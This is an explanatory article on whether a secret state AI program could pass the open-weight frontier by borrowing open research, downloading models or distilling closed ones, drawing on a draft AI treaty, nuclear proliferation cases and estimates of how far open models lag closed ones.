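# Can a secret AI program get past the open frontier by absorbing open research?

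## What is the argument that borrowed research takes a secret program only to parity?

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would work much like nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. States would promise not to build AI beyond a certain size or ability, and would let others check that they were complying. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have written drafts, and one of the fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. They fear superintelligence, which they define as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's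 destruction. They accept that the political will for such a deal does not exist yet.

The draft's central limit is on training, the computation that sets a model's parameters. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Parties would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without asking. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them, and nobody can recall the files. Scher and colleagues reason that a treaty can still stop people from making large changes to these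 models, which is the purpose of the lower cap.

The draft also covers chips so that these limits can be checked. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) On optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be a slow way to break the main cap.

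Better methods could undo all of this. The draft relies on an estimate that the training needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. Article VIII therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and into training spread across unmonitored sites. It also bans funding, teaching and publishing such work. Running existing models on monitored chips stays legal. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers would look for violations, and a state that persisted could face sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

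A government might sign all this and still cheat, either to gain a lead or because it suspects that its rival is already cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. Without some way to check compliance, rivals may be unable to reach a deal that both want. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI firms that agree to slow down but see each other's internal progress only after a lag. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A secret state project extends that lag until it is discovered.

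A covert program is AI development that a state or organisation hides because an agreement forbids it or requires them to declare it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) has in mind something like a secret Manhattan Project, with skilled security and data centres that inspectors may not know about.

### What a covert program can take without stealing

A covert program's staff can read every published paper, reuse public code and download open-weight models. They can also pay for access to a commercial model, collect its answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. A program that does all this and publishes nothing is free-riding on work that others paid for. Ideas are well suited to free-riding because one person's use leaves no less for others. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes this point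 about algorithms and software, but adds that copying an idea still takes time and effort, and that firms do original research partly to stay good enough to absorb other people's.

Theft differs from borrowing open research because it can obtain unpublished work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the ways an adversary might replace a model that its maker withholds: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and rival releases. Commey's model adds them into a single rate, which is reasonable when the question is only how soon the adversary gets a substitute. The parity argument has to separate them because it covers only open research. It does not apply to a program that uses a spy to steal a leading lab's newest methods. Scher doubts that corporate security would hold against a well-resourced state, partly because an algorithmic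 secret is often a small piece of knowledge. Researchers who change employers and talk about their old work are a borderline case.

### Three lines, not one

"Frontier" is a slippery word in this debate. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that it sometimes means the most capable models of the moment and sometimes any model above a danger threshold, whatever else exists. For a covert program it helps to keep three lines apart:

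- The open frontier is the most capable AI that anyone can get or build from published research and open-weight models at a given date.
- The closed frontier is the most capable AI that any developer holds at that date, released or not.
- The treaty limit is the amount of training, or the level of capability, that the agreement forbids its parties to exceed.

Parity, in what follows, means being level with the open frontier.

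Under the draft's numbers, the three can diverge widely. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, five times the proposed cap, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, took about three times the cap. Stronger open-weight models have come out since, such as Kimi K3 in July 2026, but suppose for simplicity that gpt-oss-120B is the best open model when the agreement takes effect, and that some company privately holds a better one. Four imaginary programs might then stand as follows.

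| What the program does | Open frontier | Closed frontier | Training caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the open model and runs it | Level | Behind | Not exceeded, since it has trained nothing |
| Trains its own model from scratch with 2×10^24 FLOP and the same methods | Behind | Behind | Twice the main cap |
| Trains the downloaded model further with 2×10^23 FLOP | Ahead, at least in some skills | Probably behind | Twice the cap on further training |
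| Finds a method ten times as efficient and uses 9×10^23 FLOP | Ahead | Perhaps ahead | Under the main cap, but in breach of the research ban |

The program in the second row commits a serious violation and still ends up with a worse model than it could have downloaded for free. The program in the first row has broken no training rule, yet it holds a model that the treaty would forbid anyone to make. So "no further than parity" and "no further than the treaty allows" are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

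### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs like this:

1. Borrowed work contains only what others have made public.
2. So borrowing yields at most parity.
3. A program that is content with parity has nothing to hide.
4. So only programs that want to go further than parity need secrecy.
5. Those programs must rely on their own research for the part that takes them further.

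If this argument is right, open research helps least the programs that have the most reason to hide. Treaty inspectors could then worry less about who downloads what and more about who is doing original research in secret. It would also weaken one objection to open publication before an agreement, that it gives future cheats a head start.

The intuition is that a pupil who copies the best exam script in the room cannot score higher than that script. Scher comes close to steps 1 and 2 in writing that if the leading groups neither publish nor leak their algorithms, outsiders get only what the open-source community can offer, "perhaps several months behind the frontier". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) formalizes the argument in a model of diffusion, in which a follower gets past the leader only if its own research outpaces the leader's progress, however much it borrows.

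### Epoch AI's three routes

The closest published statement of the argument is an essay about commercial competition, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The essay examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. Many Chinese companies and makers of open models are in that position. It describes three routes for such labs: innovating, by finding better algorithms and data faster than the leaders do; replicating what the leaders have found; and distilling, by training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

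Replication and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, and only innovation gives it a chance of overtaking. This is the same argument as steps 2 and 5, applied to commercial labs.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute have any edge in innovation. AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas, and some inventions help more at larger scale. Replication is sometimes quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance further in that time. Distillation looks more useful than innovation or replication to a lab short of compute, perhaps reducing the compute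 it needs several-fold, but the leaders can prevent it by keeping their best models to themselves. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but does not rule it out.

Parts of this reasoning apply less well to a covert program. Epoch AI uses "the frontier" to mean the leading companies, which is roughly the closed frontier, and a program could pass the open frontier long before it came near the closed one. The essay also assumes that the leaders keep advancing, whereas an agreement would try to stop them. Finally, it discounts replication partly because rich labs also learn from poor ones by reading their papers and studying their open models, but a covert program that publishes nothing gives its rivals much less to copy.

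The essay also notes that catching up makes it easier to leapfrog the leaders later, which cuts against the argument's conclusion. A program aiming to go beyond parity still avoids all the work of reaching parity. Whether open work helps it "least" then depends on whether one counts only the final step or the program's total progress, because open work may contribute nothing to that step and still supply nearly all of the total.

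### Where the argument is open to doubt

Distillation complicates step 1, that borrowed work contains only what others have made public, even though the step looks true by definition. A program that trains on a closed model's answers picks up some of the model's ability, although the company selling access publishes neither the model's weights nor its methods. The program is then drawing on the closed frontier, or on the part of it that companies sell access to.

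The conclusion that borrowing brings a program to parity at most is less secure than it looks. A program might get ahead by combining published methods that nobody has yet put together, just as a pupil who copies the best answer to each question from a different neighbour can outscore them all. Bostrom observes that once everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. A state that ran a published recipe on more chips than any open developer had would therefore also pass the open frontier, without discovering anything. But papers omit details and copying is slow, so a program might borrow everything it can find and still fall short of parity, which would fit the claim of parity at most.

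Step 3 depends on what the treaty forbids. Under the draft treaty, a program that wants only parity may freely download an open model, but it would have something to hide if it ran the model on an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s or trained it further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Step 4 makes the same claim in reverse, so it is true exactly when step 3 is.

Step 5 assumes that what a program borrows can be separated from what it discovers itself. Bostrom describes a race in which the winner "adds a single final insight to a shared corpus of ideas". Strictly, the step still holds, because that insight is the winner's own research, but it is hard to say that open work helped such a winner least. AI that can do research makes the separation even harder. Scher expects secret projects to need both human experts and computing power until AI systems become good enough at AI research, and only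 computing power after that. If an open-weight model reached that point, a covert program could download it and use it in place of human experts.

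## Does a program that aims only at parity need secrecy?

According to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, a program that aims only at parity has nothing to hide, so only more ambitious programs need secrecy. Whether that is right depends first on what the agreement forbids, which varies a good deal between proposals.

A *capability freeze* would ban only advances beyond today's best models. A *compute cap* would limit the size of training runs, whatever the resulting models can do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one. *Model controls* would go further by restricting research or the models that anyone may hold or run. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a compute cap with a research ban. Scher also considers limiting the spread of model weights and making AI chips run only approved models.

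A program can reach parity by downloading an open model, by training an equivalent from scratch, or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. The table shows when each would be a violation.

| Agreement | Downloading and running | Retraining from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability freeze | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the result is better than today's best |
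| Compute cap | Allowed | Depends on the height of the cap | Depends on whether the cap covers further training |
| Cap plus research ban | Allowed | As under a cap, and perhaps only with approved methods | As under a cap, and perhaps only with approved methods |
| Cap plus limits on possession | Forbidden if the model is not approved | Forbidden if the result is not approved | Forbidden if the result is not approved |

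### How the answers change with the agreement

The argument is strongest under a capability freeze, where parity is legal by definition. Even there, a program might find it hard to prove that it stopped at parity. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability than compute, but settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. Testing the model afterwards does not settle the matter because, as Scher notes, evaluators cannot yet put an upper bound on a model's abilities. A state that retrained a model in good faith could overshoot, or face accusations of overshooting that it could not rebut, so it might prefer to keep the project secret.

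Retraining is the one case where it is unclear whether a program would break a compute cap, because the proposed caps differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which cap training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Retraining gpt-oss-120B, the earlier example, would take five times the lowest cap but only half a percent of the highest.

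The answer also changes with time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on compute does not stop progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a program could lawfully reproduce gpt-oss-120B's abilities under the lowest cap after about eighteen months. A parity program that had to hide in the first year could then operate openly. A research ban is meant to keep the compute requirement from falling, so if the ban worked, retraining to parity would stay illegal.

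Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a strict cap on fine-tuning existing models. Without such a cap, the legality of fine-tuning depends largely on whether inspectors count the original training run towards the total. If they do, any fine-tuning of a model that was already over the cap is a violation. If they count only the new training, almost all fine-tuning is legal.

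Limits on possession would make step 3 false outright. Scher thinks a rule about which models chips may run would probably need a list of approved models, because it is hard to show that an unlisted model cannot do forbidden research. Scher also suggests allowing new models only if code makes up no more than 5% of their training data and they score below a set level on tests of AI research. A faithful copy of a good open coding model could break that rule however little compute the copying took. But these limits would be hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone can remove or forge the data that shows where a copy of a released model came from. Checks built into chips work only on chips that inspectors monitor, so a state that wanted to keep using a banned model would have a strong reason to run it on chips the inspectors did not know about.

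### Reasons to hide an unremarkable program

A program can also break an agreement by using a legal model for a forbidden purpose, such as a cyberattack, a weapons project or, under a research ban, AI research. Scher proposes that inspectors run automated filters over the prompts and outputs of models on monitored chips to catch banned research. A state that wanted to use an ordinary open model for that research would then need chips that the inspectors don't monitor.

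Those chips may be illegal whatever they are used for, because the draft limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100s or their equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents and may miss smaller ones. An undeclared cluster between those two sizes would be illegal and hard to spot from above. A program that used one to run a downloaded model would need secrecy, and its whole model would come from open work. This is a direct counterexample to the argument's conclusion that open work gives the least help to the programs that most need to hide.

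A state may also want a base for a later breakout, a rapid attempt to build better AI before others can stop it. Chips, staff and experience are useful for that even if the program's current model is mediocre. The draft makes such a base hard to keep openly, because a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or have them disabled. A government that doubts the agreement will last, and does not want to be without AI when it ends, therefore has a reason to keep back some of its capacity from the start.

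Fear of punishment is another reason for secrecy, and modest aims may do little to reduce it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement says that unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state caught retraining last year's open model would therefore be treated the same as one trying to overtake everybody. The rule makes sense because inspectors could hardly tell the two apart by looking at a hidden cluster. But it removes much of the reward for stopping at parity, and it gives a state that has already broken the limits a strong reason to hide it. Finke considers a weaker agreement, in which signatories cannot switch off each other's chips and great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state that broke this agreement would also have a reason to hide its program, however capable the program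 was.

Parties to the draft agreement promise not to use deliberate concealment that impedes other states' satellites and other remote monitoring. A government that hid a permitted project, even out of habit or for ordinary military reasons, might therefore break the agreement.

### Iraq and South Africa

Some states have hidden nuclear programs that aimed only to match old technology. Iraq, for example, had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT is therefore a limit on possession, and Iraq could break it by matching what the United States had achieved in 1945.

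In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The study described Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college).

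Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the weapons effort, gave UN inspectors a similar account of why it became secret. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, he advised letting Israel "believe it destroyed our nuclear capacity" while Iraq accepted the world's sympathy and continued in secret. Iraq did this while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting the main research site. Staff rehearsed answers for days before each visit and led the inspectors along planned routes that avoided the secret buildings.

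The scale of Iraq's nuclear program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what UN inspectors found. Iraq had employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and the equipment and staff it deployed between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5–10 billion. One of its uranium enrichment plants had been 18 to 30 months from producing enough material for a bomb.

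That plant used an American method from the Second World War. The United States had abandoned the method soon afterwards and had long since declassified its details. According to the Middle East Policy Council, neither Washington nor Moscow believed that anyone would bother with such an outdated technique.

Iraq had some of the literature at home. Khadduri, a senior scientist in the program, took charge of its scientific documents in 1987 and found records of some 30 books and reports from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb effort, in the library of Iraq's own atomic energy commission. The Southeast Missourian's *Atoms for Peace by US gave nuclear key to Iraq* recounts that they were a gift in 1956 under Atoms for Peace, an American scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Iraq also obtained some open literature covertly, through networks of students in the United States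 whom Iraqi intelligence used to collect it from university and laboratory libraries. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, the Iraqi physicist Khidir Hamza explains that reports from American laboratories were not generally available to developing countries.

Iraq did not rely only on open work. Inspectors also found European centrifuge technology, which pointed to a leak from a commercial enrichment company. But Iraq's largest enrichment effort rested on published science, and the weapon it wanted was decades old, yet it hid the program for ten years. So Step 4 cannot be true as a general rule about secret programs.

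South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret even though it had not yet joined the NPT and so had no obligation under the treaty to evade. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had completed six of a planned seven fission bombs, had made nothing more advanced, and had since dismantled them. He attributed the program to the Soviet threat in southern Africa, the Cuban troops in Angola and South Africa's isolation. If its position became desperate, the government planned to reveal the weapons privately to the United States or another major power, hoping that power would intervene. The plan required South Africa to keep the weapons secret until a crisis, but did not require it to be ahead of any other country.

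Both cases suggest that fear of other states can lead a government to hide a program even when its technology is old. Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraq that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk that the target will seek the bomb. This is a problem for the draft AI agreement, which cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedent for its provision on military action. The threat of attack may deter some states from cheating, but it gives those that cheat anyway, including those that want only parity, a reason to hide their programs better. Iraq is only one case, though, and it had other reasons for wanting a bomb.

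### A model can be downloaded and a bomb cannot

A defender of the argument can reply that Iraq had to build something, whereas a free-rider in AI may not. Manhattan Project reports had been in a library near Baghdad since 1956, but Iraq still spent most of a decade and several billion dollars trying to make its own enriched uranium. The expensive step in AI is training, and whoever releases an open-weight model has already paid for it. A free-rider may then be able to reach parity by downloading the model and renting chips, without a program that needs hiding.

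Copying a downloaded model does not use up the original, and no inspector can count the copies. Iraq's closest equivalent was reactor fuel from France and Russia, some of it already highly enriched. The supply was limited, and the IAEA kept count of it. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to divert this fuel to make a single bomb, but the war began before it could make one.

This reply is a good one for a state that wants to run an unmodified open model on a modest scale under a capability freeze or a compute cap. The draft limits an undeclared cluster's speed and also caps its memory at 1,280 gigabytes. A model as large as a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter, so a state could run it on legal, unmonitored hardware, though not for many users at once. The draft's research ban also helps such a state, because it forbids publishing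 better methods. If the ban held and nobody released a stronger model, a copy downloaded on the first day would stay level with the open frontier for years.

The reply fails where possession itself is an offence, as it was for Iraq, because downloading the model is then a violation. It also fails for a state that needs to run many copies of the model at once or wants to fine-tune it beyond the limit, because that state has to hide the chips or the training.

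Downloading a model also doesn't give a state people who know how to train one. A state planning a breakout would want such people, and they learn by doing training runs. It is sensible for them to practise by reproducing a published model, because they can check their results against it. To outsiders, it would look pointless to spend a fortune making something anyone can download for free. Under a low compute cap it would also be illegal, so the state would have to do it in secret.

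## How close to the frontier can a program get on open work alone?

A covert program that downloads the best open-weight model matches the open frontier the same day. How much this helps depends on how far the open frontier trails the closed one. Estimates since October 2025 range from about three months to about ten, mainly because people use different tests and definitions of catching up.

### Reading a lag from test scores

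Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything in it right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale to avoid this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

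Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best open model available and finding the last date on which it would have matched or beaten every model, open or closed. The lag is the time since that date. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in mid-November 2025. On those scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out, and its lag grew by a day every day after that. Epoch AI averages the daily lags over a longer period.

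The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled data. It counts an open model as caught up if that model beats the older one in at least 5% of those recalculations. This generous test gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average to six months.

An earlier Epoch AI calculation, published in October 2025, gave a gap of three months. The rise from three to four months may not mean much, because the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months. The average gap in points also hardly changed, from about seven to eight.

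Those points suggest that the longer estimate is closer to the truth. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year, so a four-month lag now represents a gap in ability more than twice as large as it would at that slower pace.

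### Other measurements

Several other groups have measured the lag in different ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese models and runs its own tests on them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the best open one when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on hacking tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a version of Epoch AI's index that covers the same subject. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task a model can finish. The newest figures are in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis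 and counts back to the first day that a publicly released closed model had reached the open model's score.

| Source | Date | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
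| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in between. The closed frontier also moves in jumps. The top ECI score was 169 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. That gain took under three weeks, but at the usual rate it would have taken more than four months. A state that downloaded the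 best open model just before such a jump would suddenly be much further behind.

AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate, at the top of AISI's new range, seems to suggest the opposite trend. AISI had warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the top closed models at that time. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of a month or two between the estimates means little.

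Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on certain benchmarks, including a ranking of code for web pages, but two estimates put it months behind overall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind, and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Raschka's index has it 95 days behind at release. A few commentators think the gap has nearly gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote after K3's release that China's lag was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". A model can lead on selected tests and still trail overall by any of these amounts, and the overall figures matter more for a program that needs general ability.

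### Why private tests show a longer lag

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary most with whether developers can see the test. One analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first reached it. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

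One likely reason open models do worse on private tests is that their developers tune them harder to public benchmarks, either deliberately or by letting test questions slip into the training data. Epoch AI considers deliberate tuning a plausible explanation, and accepts that its own index may understate the gap because it relies on public benchmarks.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect could be. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

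Tuning to the test may not explain all of this. PortBench is a different kind of task, and strong models bunch together near the top of an easier test. Private tests can also be unfair to open models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. CAISI avoided this by using its own servers. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

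A covert program's staff would care about their own tasks, which nobody has tuned the model for. So the private figures are probably the better guide for them, and eight to ten months is probably more realistic than three or four.

### Unreleased models

All of these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test, so they leave out unreleased closed models. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, but must have had it before either date. Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models altogether, for safety or commercial reasons.

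The time a company has a closed model before releasing it adds to the true lag. If open models match a closed model four months after its release, and the company had it for three months before that, the open frontier is seven months behind. Open developers have private models too, but these don't shorten the lag, because a free-rider can't download them. So a measured lag, if the test is fair, is a lower bound on the distance to the closed frontier, and nobody outside the companies knows how much to add.

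### Downloading a model and rebuilding one

A program that downloads a model gets everything the model can do without having to understand how it was made. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how easy this can be. Its staff took the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, ran them on rented servers, and checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published test results. CAISI's full assessment is dated 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. Some know-how still helped, since without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics questions, scores on those tests were 5–10% lower.

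Rebuilding the same model from papers is much harder, because open developers publish the weights but only part of the method. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A program with the weights of such a model can run and adjust it but cannot repeat the training run.

Developers also tend to withhold their reinforcement-learning environments, the automatically scored practice tasks on which a model improves by trial and error after its first training on text. GLM-5.3 shows how much this later stage can matter. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". A program that had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had a model built on that base, but it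 would still have needed Z.ai's methods and practice tasks, or equally good ones of its own, to produce GLM-5.3. Two months later, it could download the new model.

Papers seldom describe everything that failed. A team working from a paper knows that a method worked for its inventors, but has to find out which variations break it and whether it still works with different data or on a larger model. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. A lab could skip most of those experiments if reading other people's work gave it all it needed. It also needs engineering skills, such as keeping a large training run going when chips fail, which people learn mostly by doing.

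### Two cases of replication

Even so, capable teams have rebuilt important systems from very little information. AlphaFold 2 is the better documented case. An academic team nearly reproduced it in seven months. The team knew the system's rough plan and that it used a type of neural network called attention, but not the detailed design or the training methods. Google DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own program, RoseTTAFold.

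On a standard measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute. The academics who built RoseTTAFold got this close with only hints about AlphaFold 2's method, so a covert program with the full paper should do better. The unpublished details would have helped the academics close the remaining ten-point gap.

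Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, on 12 September 2024, and several labs had their own within months. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and guesses very roughly that o1 took ten times as much. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. These lags are all measured from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had presumably finished the work some time earlier.

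But the successful teams were unusually strong. DeepSeek already had a good base model and experienced staff. Teams that fail to replicate a result generally release no model or paper, so the known cases make copying look quicker and more reliable than it is. These cases also suggest that learning that something is possible helps a good deal, because rivals then know where to put their effort. An agreement that banned publishing methods might still let rivals learn that a result is possible.

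### What distillation adds

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The answers can include the teacher's written-out reasoning. (In the original technique the student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, which companies selling access usually don't reveal in full.)

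DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and several smaller models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family as students. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME and MATH, two benchmarks of competition mathematics, and GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The sizes count only the parameters in use at any one time.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
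| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Ordinary training would take several times as much compute to reach the students' GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach their MATH scores (Epoch AI's wording is "multiple orders of magnitude"). A program that aims for one narrow skill may therefore save far more compute than one that aims for a good general model.

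Epoch AI's estimate that distillation saves several-fold, but probably not tenfold, applies to general ability and rests on thin evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods behind it, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People like answers from OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller distilled versions of its main ones, almost as much as answers from the originals. Voters who saw answers from both chose GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

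Distillation takes very little training compute. The R1 data was around 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on one pass over that data would take less than 10^21 FLOP, well within what the draft agreement allows without approval. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Training the same student on that much data would take about 2×10^22 FLOP, which would need approval but is still well below the draft's limit on further training of existing models. A cap on training compute would therefore do little to stop distillation. The student must already be a decent model, but free-riders can download one.

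### Can a student beat its teacher?

This matters for the first step of the parity argument because, if students never surpassed their teachers, distillation could bring a program level with the closed models it has access to, but no further. None of the Qwen students beat R1 on any of the three tests. But they were all smaller than R1 and trained only to imitate it, so their scores cannot show what a larger student, or one trained further after distillation, could do.

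There is no obvious reason a student model can't surpass its teacher. A program could take answers from several teachers with different strengths, or keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, so that the student doesn't learn the teacher's mistakes. It could also follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI, drawing on the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, thinks labs probably need this stage anyway to make a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

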